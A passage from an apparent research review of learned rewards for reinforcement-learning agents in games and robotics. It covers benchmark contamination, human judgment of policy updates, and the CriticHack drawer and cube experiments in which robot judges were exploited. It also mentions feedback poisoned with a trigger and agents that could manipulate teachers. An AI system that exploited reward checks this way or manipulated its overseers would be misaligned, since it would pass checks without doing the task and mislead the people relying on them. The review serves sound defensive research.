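Which score a paper reports can matter more than which algorithm it uses. Some papers report the best score an agent reached at any point in training, and others report the score at the end. An Atari method called CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, partly because CURL's reported scores were maximums. When DER was scored the same way, it did much better than CURL.

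### What the language model already knew

A further problem for these comparisons is that a language model may have seen material about the test tasks in training. MiniGrid's source code, guides to NetHack and the standard rewards for many robot tasks are all public. Wang and colleagues say they can't determine whether their models had seen MiniGrid's code or descriptions of it. Cardenoso and Caarls compared generated rewards with the IsaacLab simulator's own rewards, which a model could in principle have memorised.

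Memorised knowledge is still useful to a designer whose task is equally well known. The result is misleading when a paper presents it as evidence that the method would work on a new task.

Most evidence on how much prior exposure to test problems inflates results comes from outside games and robotics. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined reports that the language model Qwen2.5 got better at mathematics even when trained with random or incorrect rewards. They found that the model had probably seen widely used test problems before. On new problems it couldn't have seen, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. This shows that prior exposure can completely change a conclusion about rewards, but not how much it inflates results in MiniGrid or Isaac Gym.

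A designer can test whether the model relies on memory by changing the environment. In the key-and-door world, the designer could renumber the seven actions, replace the key and door with invented objects, and give the model a full description of the new rules. If the generated rewards get much worse, the model was relying partly on memory. An environment published after the model's training ended is a stronger test.

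### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

When there is no success test, the person who gave the feedback may have to judge whether the agent improved. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people do this, with 280 participants recruited online. The agent moved around a grid collecting coloured balls, some adding points and some subtracting them, while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants marked the agent's wrong actions and gave better ones. The program then switched to whichever of several pre-trained policies best matched their corrections.

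These updates often failed to help. In a group that had to accept every update, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the grid where the person had given feedback, but only 65% improved its average score over 18 different grids.

The other participants watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the grid they had just corrected, another on a random grid, and a third on the grid where the two agents' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the grid they had just corrected chose correctly 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those who saw the grid with the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time and ended up with better agents than the random-grid group.

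People's sense of their own understanding was unreliable. Those who saw the familiar grid gave the demonstration higher ratings for showing the effect of their feedback, even though they were worse at spotting harmful updates.

The program found the most revealing grid by using the true reward, which a designer who relies on feedback usually doesn't have. Solomon and colleagues cite earlier work that instead searches for situations where two policies choose different actions. This search doesn't require a reward, so a designer could use it to choose which clips to show before asking whether the new agent is better.

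## Checking a learned reward before and during training

A reward model can score recorded behaviour accurately and still train a bad agent, because its accuracy is an average over the recordings, while the agent searches for whatever behaviour scores highest. Suppose a model scores 999 of 1,000 recorded clips correctly but gives a 1 to the last clip, which shows a trick with a true value of 0. Its average error is only 0.001. If the best behaviour has a true value of 0.9, an agent that maximises the model's score will learn the trick instead and earn a true reward of 0.

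That loss is the policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return. In *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) state the general result that a reward model can have a small error on its training data and still leave the agent with large regret. A large error can also come with small regret. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network that closely matched the true reward on an expert's moves in a grid world but gave quite different values when the grid changed. In one altered grid, these values still led to a good policy. In another, they would have rewarded the agent for walking to an object that destroys the goal.

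Training an agent on a learned reward tends to expose the reward's important errors. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that agents trained on a wrongly learned reward moved away from the behaviour in the reward's training data and towards behaviour that earned a high predicted reward but a low true one. Irrelevant features, mistaken preferences and hidden parts of the state all made this worse. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judging a nut-assembly task often reported success before the robot had finished. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task.

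### When success and a new failure rise together

Anyone who measures success will notice if the score rises while success stays at zero. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that this comparison misses. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure* if the arm failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

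The initial policy had learned only from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it with PPO for 5,040 episodes. The reward was the probability of success that Robometer, the robot judge trained on over a million recordings, gave after seeing eight frames of the attempt. Other runs used different rewards, including the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts per policy:

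| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another robot judge | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so training on true completion may not have changed wrong-object failures. All five Robometer runs increased these failures. If the two rewards had the same effect, a gap this large would occur with probability 0.008. The published recipe rewards predicted progress and ends the episode once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

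The fault also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the initial policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, but only to 10.0% after training on true completion, a difference of 14.2 points between the trained groups (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0). Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% after Robometer training and to 20.0% after training on true completion, so a designer who watched only the success rate would have missed the fault.

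### How the accuracy figure hid the fault

Robometer also looked accurate before training. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall but only 0.539 when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

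The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures. The other 352 mostly made little progress, and Robometer separated these from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The average is

$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914=0.850$$

With a different initial policy and cabinet layout, Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (AUROC 0.372), even though its overall AUROC stayed at 0.813.

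Robometer's scores depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", all the scores fell to almost zero. When the instruction named the top drawer instead, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher, 0.747 against 0.602.

### Which outcomes training makes more common

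A simple rule explains why success and wrong-object failures rose together. Suppose training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau)-\beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

Here τ is one complete attempt, r(τ) is its score, and π₀(τ) and π(τ) are its probabilities under the initial and trained policies. The second sum is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the policies are identical and grows as they become more different. β sets the strength of the penalty.

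At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another can't raise the total. An extra bit of probability must therefore be worth the same for every attempt:

$$r(\tau)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}-\beta=\text{constant}$$

Solving for π(τ) gives

$$\pi(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each attempt's probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. This example uses made-up scores, with β = 0.5 and the same score for every attempt with a given outcome:

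| Outcome | Share before | Score | e^(r/β) | Share × factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

Wrong-object failures become more common even though they score below successes, because they replace low-scoring failures. When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and an outcome's share grows if its average score is above the overall average, which is 0.38 here.

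With a much weaker penalty, the policy almost always produces the outcome with the highest score. At β = 0.01, over 99% of attempts succeed. But if the scores for success and wrong-object failure were swapped, the success rate would rise from 17% to 31% at β = 0.5 and fall below 1% at β = 0.01. Moderate training would therefore look like progress, even though further training would make the policy fail almost every time.

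Luo and colleagues saw this kind of collapse in a simpler setting, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns fed into an unchanged policy. In one run using the Robometer reward, successes fell from 12 out of 64 to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

The rule is exact only for the best policy under this penalty. Fine-tuning a whole network also creates behaviour that the initial policy never showed, so the rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For another reward, a classifier trained on outcome labels, the rule predicted that success would rise by 33.3 points, but the measured rise was 15.9.

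### A prediction made before training

Because the rule needs only the initial policy's attempts, Luo and colleagues could test it in advance on a second task. A simulated robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy usually took the place of stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for those two outcomes, not between the target's score and the average of all attempts.

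Robometer gave higher scores to stacks built from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. With a near-red decoy in that favoured position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the team predicted that training would increase the mistake. It predicted no increase in the other two arrangements:

| Arrangement | Prediction | Decoy stacks before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the favoured position | Increase | 20% → 69% |
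| Target in the favoured position, near-red decoy in the other | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Decoy in the favoured position, sometimes near-red and sometimes blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

The blue decoy made a difference because Robometer could distinguish it from the target. The policy chose the same position for both colours, and the target's position now had the higher average score.

Comparing average scores correctly predicted the result in all nine of the team's studies that retrained the whole action-generating network, and seven of those predictions were made before training.

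### Repairing the score

A wrong-object failure scores well because the robot has moved an object that the instruction didn't name. Luo and colleagues removed the credit for that movement without new labels. After each simulated attempt, a program restored the saved states, put every unnamed object back where it had started, rendered the eight frames again and sent them to the same Robometer model. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction hadn't named, now appeared to leave the cabinet unchanged.

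On the drawer task, the average score given to wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Training on the repaired score raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same changes as training on true completion produced. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained with the repaired score opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

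Two controls show that moving the objects back was the part of the repair that mattered. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back left the fault in place. Training with no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes. The successful repair requires a simulator during training and a list of the objects that the task involves, and it would not correct a robot that handles the right object badly.

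### What other robot judges miss

Liang and colleagues, whose survey sorted robot judges into families, also tested 27 of them on a benchmark called RRM-Bench-1K. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved or lost, and whether each camera showed enough to judge it. Four sets of videos separate real success from signs that usually accompany it:

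- The robot makes the right movement without the required effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
- It handles the wrong object, uses the wrong destination or breaks the required order.
- It achieves something and then undoes it.
- The camera doesn't show the decisive part of the scene.

Judges were good at choosing between finished attempts. For the best three, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases, compared with less than half for random choice. But good final scores didn't imply good judgments along the way. This table shows six of the judges, using one camera. Ranking agreement is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. A setback is a one-second step in which the robot loses progress:

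| Judge | Ranking agreement on final results | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, shown the whole video | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |

The general-purpose models in the first two rows rarely flagged a setback and missed most of them. Flora-Rewarder detected almost half but also flagged many setbacks that hadn't happened. Judges did somewhat better when the robot undid something it had achieved, and Robometer detected more than half of those cases. In one video, a robot putting books away knocked over the shelf. Five of nine judges lowered their scores when the shelf fell, but VLAC-Cut's score ended higher than it was before the fall.

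General-purpose models recognised dropped objects much more often than objects put in the wrong place. Unlike a drop, which looks like a setback, a wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge checks the instruction.

None of the judges could report that the camera hid the outcome. When the view contained no evidence about the task, most models that compared two images at a time still reported progress. Additional cameras improved the judges that had a separate input for each view, but not Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into one picture.

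A common test of robot judges misses these problems because it only checks whether scores rise over time in successful videos. A judge whose scores simply increased with elapsed time would get a perfect result. RoboReward-4B did well on this test, scoring 0.81 out of 1, but detected only 4% of setbacks. Liang and colleagues conclude that none of the judges is good enough yet to reward an agent at every step.

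### A procedure for training on a learned reward

1. Run the initial policy a few hundred times, sort the attempts by outcome and compare their average scores. If a kind of failure outscores the attempts it could replace, expect training to increase it.
2. Choose a measure of success that the agent won't train on, and count each kind of failure separately.
3. Collect new labels on the agent's latest behaviour throughout training.
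4. Add real failures to the reward model's training data, especially ones that look like progress.
5. Limit how far the agent can exploit the score. Stop if the independent measure falls or a kind of failure becomes more common.

### Scoring the first failures

The first step takes far fewer attempts than training. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts per check, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a physical robot, a person can sort the videos by hand. In the 120 trials of the initial drawer policy on the Franka arm, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have given the same warning there.

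The evidence for this check comes from one team and two tasks, and the team had already decided which failure to look for. A designer has to watch the failures to decide how to group them. The check also can't score behaviour that the initial policy never produces. If agents discover a new trick later in training, as Motif's agents did when they learned to hallucinate the oracle, the first few hundred attempts may contain no sign of it.

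### Keeping an independent measure

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, propose scoring the agent with a panel of judges that it never trained on. The designer compares how much the training score and the panel's score rise between the first and last versions of the agent:

$$\text{confirmed share}=\frac{\text{rise in the panel's score}}{\text{rise in the training score}}$$

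If the training score rises by 0.20 and the panel's score rises by 0.05, the panel confirms a quarter of the gain. A negative ratio means the panel scores the agent lower than before. The ratio is unreliable when the training score has barely changed, so a report should show both changes beside it.

A panel helps only if its members have different faults. In the drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues scored every policy with Robometer, including those trained on other rewards. Robometer's average score rose by 0.057 for the policies trained on RoboReward and by 0.062 for those trained on true completion. Using Robometer as the independent measure would therefore have made the two groups look almost equally improved, although wrong-object failures had risen by 11.6 points in the first and hardly at all in the second. The independent measure needs a different source of information, such as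 the simulator's state or a person who knows which drawer the robot should open.

Wan and colleagues also warn that error estimates made before training can stop applying. Suppose a designer finds that 95% of a judge's scores fall within 0.1 of the truth on the initial policy's attempts. Training changes which attempts the judge scores and favours those it overrates, so the 95% figure may no longer hold. The designer can measure how much the error has grown by labelling a fresh sample of the latest policy's attempts.

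### Refreshing the labels

The strongest evidence for collecting labels throughout training is still the Atari work of Ibarz and colleagues, where agents exploited frozen reward models in three games. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that a learned reward that worked for the agent trained alongside it could fail to train a new agent from scratch. How badly it failed depended on the reward model's design and the mix of behaviour in its training data. They recommend routinely testing a finished reward by training new agents on it.

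Some finished rewards do train new agents well. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward. New agents trained on the corrected rewards performed close to the best possible level in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but performance on the glucose task got worse with much longer training. The paper recommends training a new agent for the same number of steps as the agent used during the repair.

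Fresh labels also can't correct a mistake that the labeller doesn't notice, such as the simulated robot hand's false grasp.

### Adding failures to the training data

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that models that judge robots' attempts at tasks are too generous because they learn mostly from successful demonstrations. They tested three such judges on videos of real robots that people had scored from 0 to 100: ReWiND, which creates artificial failures by altering successful videos; GVL, which prompts GPT-5; and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict rewards. The judges ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as people did 72% to 77% of the time for simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% of the time for tool-use tasks. Guessing would give 50%.

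In one of the team's own videos, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three judges scored the attempt highly. In another, a robot spilled some nuts beside the plate while pouring them, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, but not on the hardest ones. Adding a score for each moment of a failed video improved accuracy by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. GVL generated these scores, and the team used people's preferences to choose among its answers. The examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so the gain could be smaller on new tasks. The team also didn't train an agent on the improved scores.

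Vision-language models may have seen plenty of accidents online, but Tian and colleagues argue that such videos rarely show robots or how severely a person would mark the failure. Cameras also miss information such as force and touch, but this can't explain all of the errors, because people recognised these failures without it.

VLAC-Cut was trained on failures, setbacks and recoveries. On RRM-Bench-1K, it had the best combined record on setbacks among the specialised judges that used one camera. Yet it scored about half of the failed attempts in the first two sets of videos as high as a typical success. Training on drops and missed grasps may not teach a judge to check where the object ends up.

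Luo and colleagues got good results from labelled failures on the drawer task. They trained a small classifier on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled, 288 of them from policies in earlier training experiments. Using the classifier's output as the reward raised success by 15.8 points in the second drawer layout, with no increase in wrong-object failures. The classifier was specific to that task, so it lacks the main advantage of a general robot judge.

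### Limiting what the agent can exploit

The simplest limit is to keep the agent close to its initial policy. In the drawer experiments, this would only have slowed the rise in wrong-object failures. In the second layout, Luo and colleagues tested the policies trained on Robometer four times during training. Success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points, and wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points, so stopping at any of these tests would have brought extra failures along with the improvement.

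Another common defence is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose disagreement is a warning. Suppose three models give one behaviour scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and all give another 0.6. The first has the higher average, 0.7, but subtracting the standard deviation of 0.28 leaves 0.42, so an agent that uses the adjusted scores prefers the second. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a smoother discount and also lowers an action's score when simulated human feedback about it is ambiguous.

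Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles of language models are more robust if their members were pretrained separately, but that agents can still exploit failures that the members share. It also cites a study in which disagreement was only weakly related to error. In the drawer task, Robometer and RoboReward both overrated the wrong drawer, which suggests that reward models for robots can share mistakes too.

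A third approach filters the agent's experience. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, check a new step before adding it to the replay buffer:

1. If the reward received is close to what the agent's reward model predicted, the program stores the step as usual.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new step in its data and one without.
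3. It runs both copies for a while and scores their behaviour with the agent's current reward model and value function.
4. If the copy that learned from the step scores lower, the program discards the step and restarts the episode.

In one test, an agent had to push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gave a bonus of 5 for pushing the box downwards. The reward model had learned from a version of the task without the bonus, so it gave a low score to the copy of the agent that pursued the bonus, and the program rejected the step. Checking after a single update was unreliable because the copies did not yet behave differently.

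Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the faults. The checks made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. The method also needs some early experience without reward hacking. Without that experience, it did no better than an ordinary agent. In the robot tasks, random movement provided it because it rarely triggered the faults.

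The extra checking wasn't always necessary, since freezing the reward model after the early experience matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Freezing failed badly where the model contained errors. In one run on Ant, the predicted return rose far above anything the agent could achieve while its true performance collapsed.

Opryshko and colleagues also examined whether a penalty for leaving a safe policy could have worked in the four grid worlds. They calculated whether any penalty strength would rank the policy trained on the true reward above both the safe policy and the hacking policy. In the game of collecting diamonds and avoiding rocks, no strength did this for any of the ten seeds. In another grid world, some strength worked for 40% to 100% of seeds, depending mainly on how they turned the agents' value estimates into action probabilities. When good behaviour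 differs from the safe policy as much as hacking does, a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking also prevents the good behaviour.

The filter depends on a reward model that already ranks hacking below useful behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which the agent circles to collect boosts instead of finishing the race. If the reward model has learned to give high scores to collecting boosts, the filter will accept the circling. It would probably also have accepted the wrong-drawer attempts, because Robometer gave them high scores from the start.

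## Problems the surveys call unsolved

Checks can reveal that a learned reward is flawed without showing how to get a better one. Between 2023 and 2026, several research groups surveyed the field and listed the problems they considered unsolved. Later experiments have narrowed some of these problems and made others more precise.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the problems into those of human feedback, the reward model and the policy. It calls a problem tractable if better methods could solve it while still using people's judgments to train a reward model that trains the agent, and fundamental if solving it would need a different approach. The paper describes the boundary between these two types as soft. Most of its examples come from chatbots, so only part of its list applies to games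 and robotics.

Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi list six gaps that concern agents in environments. Their survey is weak evidence that the gaps exist, because it describes papers one at a time without comparing results. They also used ChatGPT to help summarise the cited works. Their list is more useful as a set of questions to ask about later experiments.

### Long instructions and several levels of detail

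Most agents that learn from language accept one level of detail at a time, such as a single instruction or description. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi want agents that can use several levels together. They also want agents to learn from longer texts, because a short instruction specifies exactly what to do and leaves the agent little to work out.

One system in the survey, by Mirchandani and colleagues, already connects two levels. Its first classifier detects whether the agent has completed a simple instruction, and its second estimates whether that instruction is relevant to the larger task. In the key-and-door world, "pick up the key" would be relevant to "reach the green square".

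Language models have since made it much easier for agents to read long texts. SPRING, for example, could use a whole research paper as its guide to Crafter. It is less clear how to combine several kinds of feedback. In tests by Metz and colleagues, averaging reward models worked well on one robot but not on another.

A longer text also has to contain the right information. Liang and colleagues point out that an instruction usually names the goal but rarely the stages or constraints. They suggest a structured description of the task's parts and their order. A judge could then score progress within a stage, such as carrying a cup, and separately check what the movement doesn't reveal, such as whether the cup is on the right shelf. Judges that name the current stage before scoring still reported a setback in about a third of the one-second steps where the robot was making progress.

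### Advice the agent should reject

Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi argue that an agent should be able to reject feedback and, ideally, learn even from wrong feedback. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) ask how far an agent should imitate a good human player and when it should try to do better. An agent that always imitates the player never discovers a better sequence of actions.

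Retzlaff and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Bareinboim showing that agents that ignore human advice are more likely to end up with a suboptimal policy, even when the human's decisions are less accurate. For example, an adviser who names the right action 40% of the time is far more useful than an untrained agent's guess among seven actions, which is right 14% of the time.

This problem is much smaller when the environment provides a correct reward. The agent can then evaluate a teacher's action by its results, as HIL-SERL does, or rely less on advice as its own policy improves. It can also learn when to ask for advice.

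When the feedback is the only definition of the task, the agent has no independent evidence for rejecting it. The agent can compare answers with one another, which helps if the mistakes are random, as most of the simulated mistakes in B-Pref are, but not if a teacher is consistently wrong. Casper and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which someone rewards harmful behaviour whenever a particular trigger appears. They class this problem as tractable but say it is unclear how feasible such attacks are.

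### Teachers who cannot judge the task

Most papers assume that the teacher knows the task and the environment, and often the best action too. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi list this assumption as another gap. Casper and colleagues divide its failures into a tractable problem, where a person can't see enough to judge, and a fundamental one, where a person has all the information but still can't evaluate the behaviour. The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is an example of the tractable problem.

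The evidence for the fundamental problem comes from experiments on text. In one experiment, people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by a language model. Most game and robot experiments use tasks that a person can judge from a good video, so they provide little evidence for or against the problem.

Even on simple tasks, comparisons can mislead when people overlook something. In an example from Casper and colleagues, people always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its benefit and value it at 0. They therefore prefer A in 60% of comparisons, although they value B at 4 on average. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these comparisons would give A a reward log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than B's. Numerical scores would put the actions in the right order, but people give scores less consistently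 than they make comparisons.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe a debate about whether learning from human feedback solves the problem of badly specified goals. Critics say that an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgment, as the robot hand did, or to manipulate the teacher into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. Casper and colleagues take their examples of misleading behaviour from chatbots, so it is still unclear how much this matters for robots.

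Replacing the person with a model doesn't solve the problem of a missing view. None of the judges tested on RRM-Bench-1K could report that the outcome wasn't visible to the camera. Liang and colleagues want judges that can abstain, lower their confidence when less is visible, and request a better view. The closest existing system, ProgressLM, can output "unanswerable", but it does so when the scene doesn't match a reference demonstration.

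Extra cameras are the most promising remedy. All five judges with separate inputs for each camera did better with a poor main view plus two other views than with one good view alone, but their judgments still depended on which camera supplied the main view. Tests also need to change, because the usual scoring penalises a judge for correctly leaving its score unchanged when the task isn't visible.

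### One reward for people who disagree

Competent teachers may want different things. Casper and colleagues consider it a fundamental problem that one reward function can't represent a diverse group. If 60% of people want a delivery robot to take the quickest route and 40% want it to keep further away from them, a single reward model favours speed, and the agent takes the quickest route every time. Most methods treat the disagreement as noise. Zhao and colleagues proved that yes-or-no preferences can't reveal a mixture of several reward functions without more context.

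Yu and colleagues suggest replacing the single reward with a separate reward for each goal and adjusting the balance between them. The named criteria that Torne and colleagues used for robot tasks are a working version of this idea. When several people share a robot, somebody still has to choose whose preferred balance it follows.

### Telling the teacher what the agent has learned

Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi want a continuing exchange in both directions, but in most of the work they review, language feedback goes only from the teacher to the agent, often at fixed times. Retzlaff and colleagues see the lack of explanations as the main obstacle, since a teacher who doesn't know what the agent has learned can't tell what to correct.

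They describe several ways to improve the exchange:

- A robot can choose questions that also reveal what it has learned. People found these questions easier to answer.
- An agent can slow down when it is uncertain, which shows the teacher where feedback would help most.
- A person can mark the part of the image that matters when giving a rating. In one experiment, this reduced the amount of feedback the agent needed.
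- After calling an action bad, a person can name a different situation in which it would have been right. This made learning faster.

Standard explanation methods don't fit this purpose well. Many produce a heat map of the pixels that influenced a network's output for one image. The map doesn't show why the agent chose one action over another or what reward it predicted. Explanations are also unreliable while a network is poorly trained, which is when an agent usually needs the most feedback.

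Reward models also need to be explained. Yu and colleagues describe a method that adds potential-based shaping to a learned reward to make it easier to plot. The shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so a designer can look for mistakes in the simpler version.

Later experiments confirm that teachers often misjudge what an agent has learned. In Solomon and colleagues' study, people recognised harmful updates much more often when they saw the agents on a revealing grid instead of the one where they had just given corrections. Coroiu and colleagues found in their review that there is still little evidence about working with physical robots.

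The surveys disagree about how closely the teacher and agent should interact. Kaufmann and colleagues focus on methods that don't need the teacher to be constantly present. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* argues that the focus on robots learning in isolation from large existing datasets has overshadowed interactive learning.

The HIL-SERL experiments suggest that how much live corrections help depends on the task. The corrections made a large difference when the robot had to insert a memory card, but none when it had to flip an object.

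### From language datasets to failure datasets

Older systems, such as the one Kaplan and colleagues built for Atari, needed a dataset to teach the agent what instructions meant. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi list this need as their sixth gap, but note that it applies mostly to work from before ChatGPT. Pretrained language models have since removed much of the need for such datasets.

The training data for models that judge robots' performance contains too few real failures. Liang and colleagues point out that test platforms already record many such failures. RoboMIND, a robot dataset, also labels failures by cause. Researchers don't know which label each kind of failure needs. A falling progress score may be enough for a dropped cup, but a cup placed on the wrong shelf may need a label that names the instruction the robot broke, because the movement itself looks successful.

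Liang and colleagues propose testing whether new labels help by measuring how often the judge reports a setback for each cause of failure, then comparing that with its usual rate of reporting setbacks. A judge that reports a setback at random in 40% of steps will also report one for about 40% of dropped cups. A judge has learned to recognise drops only if it reports them at more than its usual rate, without raising more false alarms elsewhere.

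### Whether better models remove wrong feedback or move it

Yu and colleagues are optimistic about language and vision-language models, which they say have a remarkable ability to interpret what people want and define rewards. They propose a general reward model that could score many kinds of input. Liang and colleagues, however, write that "scale alone does not close the gaps".

Their own results support both views. In this table, higher numbers are better in both columns, and the setback score is an F1 score:

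| Judge | Agreement on final results | Setback score |
|---|---|---|
| RynnValue, 4 billion parameters | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| RynnValue, 8 billion | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 4 billion | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 8 billion | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Doubling the size of the two specialised judges didn't help. Among the general-purpose Claude models, which saw the whole video, stronger models scored higher on both measures. This pattern didn't hold for every kind of question, since Haiku's setback score was slightly higher than Sonnet's when the models saw only two frames at a time. In the NetHack experiments, larger judges trained better agents, which also supports the optimistic view.

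Other evidence suggests that better models leave mistakes that are harder to notice. Casper and colleagues cite a finding by Pan and colleagues that more capable agents are more likely to hack their rewards. A stronger judge may therefore not be enough if the agent also gets better at finding the judge's mistakes. According to *CriticHack*, training on a robot judge's score can raise both success and wrong-object failures. Similarly, Wan and colleagues report that in benchmarks that measure safety separately from success, policies that completed more tasks were no safer.

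Wan and colleagues conclude from about 150 methods that a high score is weaker evidence about the task when judgments take fewer resources, come earlier and are made more often. They drew this pattern from published work and did not test all the methods on the same tasks. A better judge could improve this trade-off, but the designer would still have to show that its scores remain reliable during training.

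### How far to train on a learned score

In work on language models, researchers have measured how far training can go before the reward keeps rising while true performance falls. Wan and colleagues call the same question "largely undeveloped" in robotics. They distinguish four uses of a judge, which need different kinds of reliability:

| Use of the score | Does training or selection search for mistakes? | What the judge needs | Cost of a mistake |
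|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing recordings | No | Good average accuracy, with false approvals counted separately | The agent trains on failures |
| Ranking policies or actions | No | Good average accuracy and well-calibrated scores | The designer picks the wrong policy |
| Rewarding the agent | Yes | No serious error that the agent can reach | The agent satisfies the judge without doing the task |
| Allowing or stopping an action | Yes | The same, within milliseconds | The robot damages something |

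A single accuracy figure isn't enough for the last two uses, and it can mislead even for the first two. If a judge is right about 90 of 100 clips, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. Accuracy also depends on the kind of video. One judge's accuracy differed by eight points between real recordings and videos from a learned simulation, which the researchers attributed to flaws in the simulated video. An agent that trains in such a simulation therefore needs a judge tested on simulated video.

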